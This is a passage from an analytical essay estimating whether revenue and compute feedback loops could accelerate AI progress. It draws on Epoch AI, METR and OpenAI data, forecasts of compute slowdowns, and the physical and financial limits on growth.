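| Loop | Revenue triples per 15 points | Revenue grows tenfold per 15 points |
|---|---|---|
| Larger training runs | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| Research compute and new algorithms | 0.32 | 0.67 |
| Both economic loops (from unrounded figures) | 0.79 | 1.66 |

In the tenfold case, each doubling of training compute brings in just enough revenue to pay for the next doubling, which is the limit of where the formula applies. If revenue responded even slightly more strongly to compute, the company could accelerate by training ever larger models, without discovering any new algorithms.

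In both columns, larger training runs account for three fifths of the economic loops' strength. The remaining two fifths comes from faster discovery, and its size depends on how strongly research responds to more compute, which is disputed.

OpenAI's history fits revenue tripling every 15 points much better than it fits revenue growing tenfold. Its computing power grew about 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025. If its training runs grew as fast and its algorithms became three times as efficient each year, its models should have gained about 33 points. Its run rate would then have grown 11-fold under the lower figure and about 150-fold under the higher one. It actually grew tenfold. This is only a rough check, because OpenAI doesn't publish the size of its training runs, and Anthropic's revenue grew far faster from a much smaller base.

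The economic loops alone have a strength of 0.79, below the threshold of 1. If the fourfold productivity gain applies to all research effort, the core loop adds 0.56 and the total is 1.36, well above the threshold. If the gain applies only to the third of research spending that goes to labour, the core loop adds 0.19 and the total is 0.98. Most of the range between these totals is above 1, but both totals depend on assumptions that favour the economic loops.

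### Why a total above 1 wouldn't prove acceleration

Revenue also grows through marketing and the gradual spread of existing models. If better models caused only half of the logarithmic growth in revenue, the strength of the economic loops would fall from 0.79 to 0.40.

Compute also may not grow in proportion to revenue. Anthropic's revenue rose 14-fold from the first half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, while its spending on training, research and internal use rose about fivefold. On a logarithmic scale, the spending grew 61 percent as much as the revenue. If that relationship lasted, the strength of the economic loops would be 0.48, or 0.24 if only half of revenue growth were due to capability.

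Anthropic's figures may understate the long-run response, because in early 2025 the company was spending investors' money well ahead of its sales. It has also signed contracts for far more compute than it now uses. Investor funding can make compute grow faster than revenue, as it did at OpenAI, and cheaper chips let each dollar buy more computing. But chip prices fall mostly for reasons outside an AI company, so progress that depends on cheaper chips is not fully self-sustaining.

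The elasticities can also change, because a company's revenue can grow much faster than the economy only while the company is small. The loop is much weaker if output means GDP instead of one company's sales. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, in which nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise output by 0.8 percent over the next three years. If they were right and models gained 45 ECI points in that time, the economic loops would have a combined strength of about 0.002.

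The two results can both be right. AI companies are now taking a growing share of a nearly unchanged total by drawing money from other spending and from investors. Once that share is large, their revenue can keep growing quickly only if the economy does too. Some economists doubt that it will and speak of "running out of GDP", meaning that productivity may not rise fast enough to keep paying for AI research. Acceleration could therefore begin while AI companies are small relative to the economy and stop once they are large.

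Similarly, one company can double its chip orders without much effect on the price, but if the whole industry does so, it runs into limits on factory capacity, power supply and local consent. Protests led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to figures from The Economist that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Cancelled projects over the previous three years were worth $85 billion.

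### How GATE handles the cost of growing quickly

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) describes a fuller simulation of the loop, the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model. In it, an imaginary planner divides the world's output among consumption, ordinary capital, chips, and research on hardware and software, so as to maximize the total benefit from consumption over time. Investment in AI pays for larger training runs, which let AI do a larger share of the economy's work. That raises output, so the planner can invest more.

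The strength of the loop changes during the simulation, unlike in a calculation with fixed elasticities. In GATE, compute gets more expensive the faster the planner expands it. If x is the amount of new compute bought in a year, as a multiple of the existing stock, Epoch AI's formula implies that each unit costs

((1 + a × x)^χ − 1) / (χ × a × x)

times its normal price. Here a sets how quickly expansion starts to cost more, and χ sets how steeply the cost then rises. Epoch AI considers values of χ above 2. For illustration, take a = 1 and χ = 3. A planner who buys as much compute as already exists pays 2.3 times the normal price. Buying twice that amount costs 4.3 times the normal price per unit, so twice the compute takes 3.7 times the money. The assumption that compute grows one for one with revenue fails badly in such conditions.

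Older chips also wear out or become obsolete. Epoch AI assumes that a stock of chips loses about 30 percent of its computing power a year, so without new purchases, half would be gone in about two years. A fast-growing company therefore has to spend part of its revenue on replacing the computing power it loses.

Money spent on discovering algorithms can strengthen the loop sooner than money spent on better chips, because better software makes every existing chip more useful at once, while better hardware helps only once somebody buys the new chips. If algorithms become twice as efficient, a company's old data centres do twice as much effective work the next day.

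GATE also limits how much software can improve. As software improves, its growth rate falls in proportion to the improvement still possible, measured on a logarithmic scale. If the limit were a million-fold improvement, it would halve the growth rate by the time software had improved a thousand-fold.

The link from research compute to discovery is an assumption in GATE. The growth rate of software efficiency follows Jones's equation, with money spent on software research in place of labour. The equation does not distinguish between money spent on chips, staff or agents. Users who think scarce human talent limits research can make software progress respond less strongly to spending. GATE can therefore show the consequences of an assumed response to spending, but not how large that response really is.

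The model also has no competing companies. Its planner invests based on the benefit to the whole economy, while a real company invests only if it expects to keep enough of the benefit. Two optional settings narrow this gap by making the planner uncertain about AI's future or having it ignore part of the value of research. Epoch AI acknowledges other simplifications, including leaving out data as a separate input and assuming that a better algorithm helps equally at every scale.

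### The time taken by each round

The threshold condition does not depend on how long each round of the loop takes. A loop that amplifies every gain by 10 percent accelerates progress whether a round takes a week or a decade, but the acceleration is much faster with week-long rounds. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the time one round takes the loop's generation time and argues that most economic models of AI progress neglect it.

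In these models, the growth of A, the quantity that improves, is proportional to A^r, where r is now the total strength of the feedback. If r is 1, growth is exponential. If r is even slightly above 1, A reaches infinity at a finite date. Ord shows that this jump from exponential growth to infinity comes from the choice of formula. If the growth of A is instead proportional to A × log(A), A grows faster than any exponential but stays finite at every date. Starting from 10, it reaches about 500 after one unit of time, 25 million after two and more than 10^20 after three. If we estimated a strength slightly above 1, we could not tell from that estimate whether A would grow this way or reach infinity.

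A real loop also can't reach infinity in a finite time if each round takes a fixed time, however large the gains. Suppose each round takes two years, and five successive rounds multiply effective compute by 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64. Progress accelerates sharply, but the total gain after ten years is about a million-fold, which is finite. If instead the first round takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many rounds fit into four years. Ord points out that physical limits would stop the process before then.

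Rounds of the core loop could get shorter for a while, but training runs can take three months or more. Chan and colleagues mention possible ways around this, such as repeatedly improving a model after its main training run, but it is unclear how much these would help.

The economic loop has much less room to speed up, because it depends on new chips. Epoch AI cites 1.6 to 2.2 years for building a chip factory, and GATE models that delay as a higher price instead of a wait. Anthropic buys its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. If it released a model at the end of 2026, its researchers would wait until 2028 for much of the compute bought with that model's revenue, unless the company rented existing chips at a higher price.

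## Has progress sped up as revenue and compute have grown?

AI progress sped up in 2024, but the frontier then advanced at a steady rate for about two years while revenue and compute kept multiplying. Anthropic's progress seems to have become about twice as fast since October 2025, and the outside researchers who measured this attribute most of the speedup to AI systems helping with research. No published figures show how much of it came from money.

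### What the loop predicts

When a laboratory's revenue jumps, its research compute should rise a year or more later, and its models should then start improving faster. The effect should be largest at the laboratories whose research budgets grew most.

Budgets that grow by the same multiple every year shouldn't make progress accelerate, however. The ECI rises roughly with the logarithm of effective compute. If a model gains 6.5 points whenever its effective compute grows by a factor of e, the figure Cunningham and colleagues use, 14 points a year means effective compute grows about 8.6-fold a year. Research budgets that triple every year could help sustain that growth, and the score would rise in a straight line. Progress would accelerate only if budgets grew by ever larger multiples, or if the loops became strong enough to pass the threshold.

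Because of the delay, revenue has also had little time to affect the scores. OpenAI and Anthropic have earned most of their revenue in 2026, and many of the chips they ordered this year won't arrive until 2027 or 2028. Investors paid for most of the compute behind the models of 2024 and 2025. Those models' scores may show whether extra compute speeds up discovery, but they are a poor test of whether revenue does.

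### Capability and compute since 2023

METR measures a model's capability by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The table shows this series alongside the ECI and the AI computing capacity added worldwide.

| Measure | Earlier pace | Later pace |
|---|---|---|
| Best ECI score, two joined lines | 8 points a year | 15 points a year from April 2024 |
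| Best ECI score, separate lines for two kinds of model | 6 points a year (non-reasoning models) | 14 points a year (reasoning models, from September 2024) |
| METR's time horizon (calculated from individual models) | doubled about every 9 months, March 2023 to September 2024 | doubled about every 4 months, September 2024 to August 2025 |
| AI computing capacity added each quarter | no figure | 2.5-fold a year since 2024 |

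The two ECI rows come from different analyses. For the joined lines, Epoch AI used models released up to December 2025 and estimated the date of the break from the data. The speed-up was 1.85-fold (90 percent interval 1.3 to 3.1). The break could have come any time from March 2023 to August 2024. For the separate lines, Epoch AI used scores from September 2026 and allowed reasoning models to start from a higher level.

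The frontier has shown no clear further acceleration since then. It rose 14.8 points a year from OpenAI's o1-mini (September 2024) to GPT-5 (August 2025), and 14.9 points a year from GPT-5 to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 (June 2026).

The newest score may be the start of faster progress. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in the November issue of *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174. Epoch AI's trend line, drawn before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, predicted about 168 for that month, with a 90 percent interval of roughly 164 to 174. A score at the top of that interval is unusual, but one model's score isn't enough to establish that the slope has changed.

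METR's series is harder to interpret. Judging by its scores, the time horizon doubled about every six months from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Progress was slower in 2023 and early 2024, so the later speed-up was partly a return to the earlier pace. Epoch AI found that progress in this series sped up by only 40 percent from October 2024, whereas the table suggests that the pace doubled.

METR has too few long tasks to measure the most capable models precisely. Its time-horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, ranged from under 2 hours to over 20. In its January 2026 update, *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR estimated that time horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024, but it later made a correction that lowered recent models' scores by up to 20 percent. It now considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities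 are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

Compute has grown quickly throughout, though its growth may have slowed recently. Epoch AI earlier estimated that the world's total AI computing capacity was growing about 3.3-fold a year. If quarterly additions keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the total will eventually grow at that rate too. The total includes chips that serve customers, so it is only a rough guide to research compute.

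### Why progress sped up in 2024

Reasoning models are the obvious explanation for any speed-up. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight curves to the early part of each data series and checked how well each predicted the later part. The curves ranged from a straight line to a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. The data series were the ECI, METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks and WeirdML, a coding benchmark.

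On the first three of these, two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, predicted best. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. On the ECI, the initial gap was about 5 points, or nine months of progress at the older models' pace. Several curves that bend upwards did nearly as well on individual measures, so a steady rate since 2024 is only one plausible reading.

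WeirdML showed no speed-up. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, unlike the conditions in which companies have been training models with reinforcement learning. The series also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a real change could have gone undetected. But the result fits a narrower explanation of the speed-up on three other measures, that laboratories learned to train models on tasks with answers a computer can check. Those three measures draw mostly on programming and mathematics, where such checks are easy.

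Reinforcement learning, longer computation before each answer and visible chains of reasoning all arrived within a few months of each other, so the data can't show which mattered most. Investors attracted by ChatGPT probably helped OpenAI to scale up its reasoning models, so the economic loop may have contributed to the speed-up through those models, even though the general growth of research budgets doesn't explain when the speed-up happened.

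### Why a steady rate fits both a strong loop and a weak one

If ideas are getting harder to find, steady progress could mean that the loop is strong enough to offset the growing difficulty. It could also mean that the loop is weak, and that progress would have continued at much the same pace without the extra compute.

If a laboratory's training compute grows fourfold a year, that growth would account for 9 of the 14 points, at 6.5 points per factor of e. The other 5 would come from methods becoming about 2.2 times as efficient each year.

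With a strong loop and a research return of 1, research effort has to grow 2.2-fold a year to produce those 5 points. If the laboratory had instead frozen its staff and experimental compute, better methods would have added about 3.7 points in the first year and 2.3 in the second. With a weak loop, better methods would have added 5 points a year despite the freeze. After two years, the two cases would be about 4 points apart. The uncertainty in a single model's score is almost as large; for example, Fable 5's 90 percent interval runs from 159 to 166.

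But no leading laboratory froze its research, so nobody has seen that difference. Research effort grew every year, so both cases produce the same line. Economists call this an identification problem, because the same data fit two explanations and more data of the same kind doesn't separate them.

The size of the hidden difference depends on how much of the gain came from larger training runs. Epoch AI's Anson Ho noted in February 2026 that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. If so, better methods and data produced most of the 14 points, and freezing research could have reduced the gain by several times as much as in the example. Ho suspects that better data is a likelier explanation for these gains than methods that improve with scale.

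### Comparing the laboratories

Comparing laboratories might distinguish between the two explanations, since their budgets grew at different rates. The table shows the best score for each of five developers in Epoch AI's data at two dates a year apart.

| Developer | Best ECI score, mid-August 2025 | Best ECI score, mid-August 2026 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 144.4 | 162.5 | 18.0 |
| Moonshot | 140.6 | 157.3 | 16.8 |
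| DeepSeek | 142.0 | 155.2 | 13.2 |
| OpenAI | 150.0 | 161.7 | 11.7 |
| Google DeepMind | 145.8 | 157.1 | 11.3 |

Anthropic gained the most, and its revenue and research spending also grew very quickly, as we would expect from the loop. But the choice of dates exaggerates its lead. In the five and a half months before this period, OpenAI gained about 7 points and Anthropic less than 3. Measured from the end of February 2025, Anthropic gained 20.7 points and OpenAI 19.0, a difference smaller than the uncertainty in the scores.

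Moonshot, a Chinese start-up, gained nearly as much as Anthropic with far less compute. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72 percent of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10 percent to China. Moonshot and DeepSeek started furthest behind and could copy the leaders, so their gains may come more from other companies' research than from their own. Copying also keeps Google close. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that its Gemini 4 Argon tied Anthropic's Fable 5.1 at 166 in October, the closest Google had been to the frontier since February.

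ECI scores therefore can't show which laboratories discover more. A better measure would be each laboratory's gain in algorithmic efficiency from methods it found itself, but no laboratory publishes that.

### Anthropic's acceleration

In September 2026 Anthropic reported no sustained doubling of its development pace that it could attribute to AI. In the system card it published with Claude Opus 5.5 that month, Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5-fold, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. It estimated 1.7-fold in a later card, for Haiku 5.5.

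METR, an outside research group, then worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with access to staff, training and compute records, and unreleased models' results. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's conclusion that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's own version of the ECI, progress was 1.9 times as fast, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

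Epoch AI's public scores are consistent with this. The score of Anthropic's best model rose about 13 points a year between Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, and about 22 points a year from then to Fable 5, a 1.7-fold speed-up. The frontier as a whole did not accelerate. Anthropic was behind OpenAI in autumn 2025, so some of its gain was catching up.

Mowshowitz writes that someone looking only at released models could still see a single jump, at Claude Mythos, with the same rate of progress before and after it. He thinks Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three of these models, which finished training between July and October.

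METR attributes about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI but considers that number very uncertain. If Anthropic's pace doubled and AI caused 80 percent of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace about 1.8-fold. That is less than the doubling that Anthropic said it had not seen, but the difference is well within the margin of error.

The evidence for this attribution is hard to check. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the researchers found most informative, to protect information that could help competitors, and much of it had several plausible interpretations. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) also notes that METR cited no decisive evidence that AI was the cause. In informal polls, staff estimated their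 own speed-up at about 12-fold, but METR treats this as very weak evidence, partly because one person's speed-up doesn't carry over to the whole company.

METR also warns that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress may have been unusually slow in the comparison period, which would exaggerate the acceleration. Even so, its separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's models of 15 July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

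METR is confident that the speed-up did not come from faster growth in training compute. Experimental compute may still have helped, since Anthropic's research spending also rose steeply. Claude's help to staff runs on compute that customers and investors pay for, so some of METR's 80 percent may depend on the economic loop too.

### Naam's objection

The technology writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmark trends exaggerate progress. He compares them with data from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI, and finds that AI completes much shorter tasks in real work than METR's chart implies. From June to October 2026, the length of task that OpenAI's systems could handle at an 80 percent success rate grew much more slowly than forecasters had extrapolated, including in *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI soon automates its own development. Naam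 attributes the gap to the benchmarks, which consist of tidy tasks that a computer can mark, while real research is messy.

OpenAI's figures support part of this. In October its agents completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. METR's benchmark suggests the best models can handle much longer tasks, of 16 hours or more. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79 percent of attempts to monitor training runs but only 25 percent of attempts to write code for running models.

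But success rates were rising fast. OpenAI reports that agents completed 35 percent of four-to-eight-hour tasks in October, compared with 23 percent of two-to-four-hour tasks in March. The length of tasks that agents could complete at roughly that success rate had therefore more than doubled in seven months. Naam's conclusion may depend on his choice of an 80 percent success rate, because the last failures are often the hardest to remove.

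Naam's comparison leaves out Anthropic, which he says hasn't released data as detailed as OpenAI's. It also covers how much AI can do, not what made it better. If he is right, researchers get less help from AI than the benchmarks suggest, which would weaken the core loop. The economic loop could still be strong, because extra chips can speed up experiments whoever designs them. METR's study also doesn't show what made AI better, because it looked at one company over one period, with no similar company on a smaller budget for comparison.

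### What would isolate the effect of money

To test whether more compute speeds the discovery of new algorithms, researchers would need to compare two laboratories with similar staff, AI tools and access to published ideas, one of which got more research compute for reasons unrelated to its own success. A delayed data centre, a power shortage or an export restriction could create such a difference. A funding round after a successful model would not, because the success might have caused both the funding and the later progress.

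They would then compare how each laboratory's pace changed. Suppose that better methods add 5 ECI points a year at both, after setting aside the effect of larger training runs. One laboratory's new data centre opens on time while the other's is a year late. If the first speeds up to 7 points a year and the second to 5.5, the extra compute explains about 1.5 points:

(7 − 5) − (5.5 − 5) = 1.5

The subtraction removes whatever sped up both laboratories, such as better coding agents that either could buy. If the laboratory with less compute copied the other's discoveries, the estimate would be too low. The restrictions on selling advanced chips to China come close to this experiment, but Chinese developers copy a lot from American ones, and the two groups differ in many other ways.

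Nobody seems to have published such a comparison. Whitfill and Wu came closest, but they used price changes, not sudden shortages. Cunningham and colleagues ask laboratories to publish how fast their algorithmic efficiency grows and what share of their technical advances AI produces, which would help separate the two loops. METR has shown that an outside group can see a company's compute records and unreleased results, but a comparison would need that access at two or more competing companies.

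## What happens to algorithmic progress when compute growth slows?

If the discovery of new algorithms depends on research compute, it should slow when growth in research compute slows. In the most detailed forecast of such a slowdown, some AI milestones are delayed by two to seven years. The length of the delay depends on the untested assumption that research labour cannot make up for missing chips. OpenAI's and Anthropic's spending on compute was still multiplying in November 2026, so the forecast cannot yet be checked against a real slowdown.

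### A forecast from OpenAI's own projections

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, start from METR's time horizon and let it depend on effective compute. For algorithmic efficiency, A, they use Jones's equation with experimental compute, E, in place of research labour:

Ȧ = E^λ × A^(1−β)

When E grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of A settles at λ / β times the growth rate of E. At the current growth rate of compute, A's growth rate moves halfway to that level in only months, so a slowdown in compute would soon slow the discovery of new algorithms.

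Whitfill and Anson Ho earlier put λ / β at about 0.95. From 2018 to 2025, OpenAI's research compute grew roughly 3.3-fold a year, nearly the same pace as the time horizon. At that rate, algorithmic efficiency would grow about 3.1-fold a year. If compute grew only 1.8-fold a year, half the pace on a logarithmic scale, efficiency would grow slightly less than 1.8-fold. Training runs would also grow half as fast, so the time horizon would grow half as fast too.

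Whitfill and colleagues projected future compute from OpenAI's own spending forecasts up to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. They assumed that the number of operations a dollar buys would keep growing at the historical rate, and that compute would grow after 2030 at the rate projected for that year. Under these assumptions, compute growth slows from about 2028.

| Task length and success rate | Delay in the main forecast | Delay if extra compute helps less and less |
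|---|---|---|
| One week, 50 percent | 2 years | 7 years |
| One month, 50 percent | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) | no figure |
| One month, 80 percent | 7 years | no figure |

Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them happens after 2028. A working month is about four times as long as a working week, so going from one to the other takes two doublings of the horizon, or 14 months on the old trend. The delay is about two years longer for the month milestone than for the week milestone, so those two doublings would take more than three years. The horizon would therefore grow at a little over a third of its old pace after the slowdown.

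OpenAI has since raised its planned spending on compute and infrastructure to about $856 billion by 2030. That probably delays the slowdown but doesn't prevent it. If the company's compute spending tripled every year from $50 billion in 2026, it would total $650 billion by the end of 2028, and 2029 alone would cost $1.35 trillion.

### What the forecast assumes about research

Whitfill and colleagues tested one part of their model on two families of language models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the models differ in size but use nearly the same methods. Time horizon rose with training compute in roughly a straight line on logarithmic scales. A single slope for both families explained 91 percent of the remaining variation, or 95 percent after a correction for models that had too little training text for their size. The line flattened somewhat at the top, so they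 also ran the more pessimistic version in the table.

This supports the link from training compute to capability, but it isn't evidence about the link from experimental compute to discovery, which they assumed partly to simplify the mathematics.

An appendix relaxes the assumption by adding human researchers. If OpenAI's staff kept growing 1.6-fold a year while compute growth halved, time horizon growth would fall by about 45 percent instead of 50. The appendix seems to give labour the weight of 0.67 that Ho and Whitfill estimated for compute, but swapping the two weights changes the result by only a few percentage points.

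Adding AI agents could matter much more. Suppose compute has two thirds of the weight in research and labour one third, and the growth of experimental compute slows from 3.3-fold a year to 1.8-fold. To keep discovery at its old pace, effective research labour would have to grow by an extra factor of 3.3 every year, on top of the growth in staff. Agent use by OpenAI's researchers doubled monthly in 2026, so labour could conceivably grow that fast for a while, although agents need chips too. Whitfill and colleagues say their model rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI research speeds up without more hardware. Davidson, in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, thinks there is a good chance that compute bottlenecks would not prevent one.

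Whitfill's own work with Wu suggests another reason discovery might not slow. In their near-frontier version, discovery depends on the ratio of experimental compute to training compute. If growth in both slows by the same amount, the ratio stays the same and discovery continues at its previous pace. Models would still improve more slowly because their training runs would grow more slowly, but the forecast would be wrong to attribute that delay to slower discovery.

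Recent trends don't fit well with the idea that progress slows in strict proportion to compute growth. Epoch AI estimates that the AI computing capacity added worldwide each quarter was growing about 6-fold a year in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. As that growth slowed, METR's time horizon began to double faster. This doesn't refute the model, because the chips bought in the 2023 surge may have contributed to progress only later, and OpenAI's own capacity kept growing about fourfold a year. But it suggests that a change in methods, such as the introduction of reasoning models, can outweigh a change in compute growth for a year or two.

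### What could slow compute down

Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's compute spending was growing 4-fold a year and OpenAI's 3-fold. Both are growing faster than the world's supply of chips, which is possible because OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20 to 30 percent of the world's AI compute in 2025. If the three start with a quarter of that compute and grow 3.5-fold a year while the world total grows 2.5-fold, they would need every AI chip in the world after about four years. Well before then, they would have to outbid Google, Meta and everyone else for the remaining chips.

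Construction takes longer as projects get bigger. Epoch AI estimated these waits in 2025:

| Way to add compute | Size of investment | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about half a year |
| Build a data centre | about $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or a power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
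| Upgrade a chip factory | about $30 billion | about 2 years |
| Build a new advanced chip factory | about $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

On these figures, each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year of waiting. The wait matters because investors prefer to spend in steps, seeing what each new model earns before deciding on the next step. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI would reach a trillion dollars' worth of compute around 2035 instead of 2030. But the extra wait could be as little as four months for each tenfold increase, and xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days. OpenAI's spending has also grown faster than the 2.2-fold a year that Epoch AI extrapolated from.

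Growth may pause sooner at the largest single sites. Epoch AI found that the record for computing power at one data centre had doubled every seven months since August 2024. The record was due to reach the equivalent of 1.1 million H100 chips in July 2026, and on trend it would reach nearly 5 million by October 2027. But the largest site Epoch AI expected by then would have only 2 million, with a site of 3.5 million following in November. Developers could announce more sites, but the waits in the table leave little time to build a new one by then. A laboratory can also spread a training run across several sites, so the size of the largest site need not limit the size of the run.

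Memory is mostly a constraint on serving customers. When a model writes an answer to a long document, its speed depends on how fast the chip can read from memory rather than how fast it can calculate. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the memory bandwidth of installed chips was growing 4.1-fold a year, compared with 3.4-fold for their computing power. Demand for model output is growing much faster, at roughly 10-fold a year. If it keeps growing at that rate, serving customers could crowd out research even while the total stock of chips grows quickly.

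Electricity takes longer to add than chips. AI computing already draws tens of gigawatts worldwide, about as much as New York State, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The largest American power plants have historically taken two to six years to build. Local opposition adds to the wait, but only modestly so far. Developers cancelled $85 billion of American data-centre projects over three years, about an eighth of what the largest cloud companies planned to invest in 2026 alone.

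Training runs can't keep getting longer, and they may reach their limit of about nine months around 2027. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs. If runs stop lengthening, annual growth in training compute would fall by a factor of about 1.4. At 6.5 ECI points for each factor of e in compute, that is about 2 of the 14 points the frontier has been gaining each year. Developers could make up the loss by using more chips per run, but the largest source of those chips is the compute now used for experiments.

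### The share of national income

The last limit is money, since productivity may grow too slowly to keep paying for AI research. Cunningham and colleagues cite forthcoming work on this by one of the group, the economist Basil Halperin, titled *Running out of GDP: Straight lines to long timelines*.

The limit isn't far off. The largest cloud companies planned to invest nearly $700 billion in 2026. If that doubled every year, it would pass $11 trillion in 2030, more than a third of today's US GDP of about $30 trillion. The world economy is roughly four times as large as America's, which allows two more doublings. Investment could keep doubling every year only if AI were making the economy grow very quickly.

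Once spending can rise no faster than the economy, compute grows about 1.4-fold a year, mainly because chips get cheaper. Under the proportional rule of Whitfill and colleagues, the time horizon would then double about every two years instead of every seven months.

Some people doubt that investors would stop so soon. Epoch AI's simulation GATE implies that the best course is to invest $25 trillion in AI immediately, though Epoch AI itself calls that prediction dubious. Real investors don't know what the returns will be. When Sam Altman tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chip makers reacted with disbelief.

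### The loop in reverse

The economic loop can also amplify a setback. Suppose investors lose confidence in a laboratory after it releases a disappointing model. The laboratory raises less for each dollar of revenue, so it orders fewer chips. A year or two later, its researchers run fewer experiments and its next training run is smaller than planned. The resulting model is weaker, revenue falls short again, and investors have another reason to hold back.

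The strength of the loop determines how far this goes. On a logarithmic scale, the eventual change is

first change ÷ (1 − strength of the loop)

For the economic loops that stayed below the threshold, the illustrative estimates of strength ran from 0.24 to 0.79. If the amount a laboratory can spend per dollar of revenue fell permanently by 10 percent, its compute would end up 13 percent lower than it would have been at a strength of 0.24, and 39 percent lower at 0.79. A loop strong enough to speed progress greatly when spending rises would therefore also slow it greatly when spending falls.

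The decline would not exactly reverse the growth, because researchers would keep the algorithms they had found and data centres would keep running. But chips wear out and become obsolete, so a laboratory that stopped buying them would quickly lose computing capacity. If many laboratories cut back, one with cash might gain, since owners of half-empty data centres would have to lower their rents.

The industry has become more dependent on outside confidence. In June 2026 Epoch AI found that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was about to exceed the cash their businesses generate. Once it does, they will have to draw down savings or borrow to keep expanding. According to Epoch AI, the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis attributed nearly 40 percent of US growth in the first three quarters of 2025 to AI-related investment, so a sharp cut in that investment could weaken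 the customers AI companies rely on.

Anthropic could withstand a loss of confidence better than OpenAI. Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic's IPO prospectus* reports that Anthropic made a small operating profit in the second quarter of 2026, while OpenAI's losses deepened. Anthropic held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. Even with no revenue, that would cover nearly two years of compute commitments at the level due in the twelve months after September. Its later commitments are harder to escape, because it must book much of its capacity years before it knows how much customers will use. Some agreements depend on conditions such as how much capacity the supplier delivers, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026), so Anthropic may pay less than the stated totals.

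Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have said what it would cut first. The nearest evidence comes from chip shortages, when demand was strong. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* describes OpenAI closing its video service, Sora, as use of its coding assistant surged. Anthropic tightened subscribers' usage limits at busy hours and stopped some outside tools from drawing on flat-rate subscriptions. Both companies cut back less profitable uses of their models. Companies have also cut back research at times, as Google did when it paused some projects during a large training run in 2024.

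A loss of confidence that left a company short of money would give it a reason to protect serving and cut research, because customers bring in cash this month, while an experiment may bring in nothing for a year. The company would still have to pay for chips under existing contracts, and it could give researchers any that customers didn't want. The effect on discovery could therefore be mild until the contracts ran out and severe afterward. Research on unusual ideas would probably be cut first, since OpenAI's researchers complained of losing chips to language models even when money was plentiful.

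### Would researchers turn to frugal algorithms?

Much of the measured progress in algorithms has come from methods whose advantage grows with scale. If all progress came from such methods, it would eventually stop once compute stopped growing. Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme model in which capability is min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithm and T is the size of the training run. If T stops growing, capability can never exceed T², however good the algorithm.

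Gundlach and colleagues' figures are less extreme. They estimate that pre-training efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year at frontier scale and 1.5-fold a year at small scale. On a logarithmic scale, the small-scale rate is a little under half the frontier rate, so if only the small-scale rate remained without larger runs, progress would slow by more than half but would not stop.

Even this may be too pessimistic if, as Cunningham and colleagues suggest, laboratories with a fixed amount of compute would look for methods that get more out of it. They suggest that people don't already know a design that would produce superintelligence if only they had enough compute to use it well, because a company has no reason to search for an algorithm that it lacks the compute to run, and couldn't confirm that it worked. Economists use the term "directed technical change" for this tendency to develop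 technologies that suit the resources that are cheap at the time.

A method that uses little compute also takes less compute to confirm, because researchers can test it at the size they plan to use and don't have to guess how it will behave in a run a hundred times larger.

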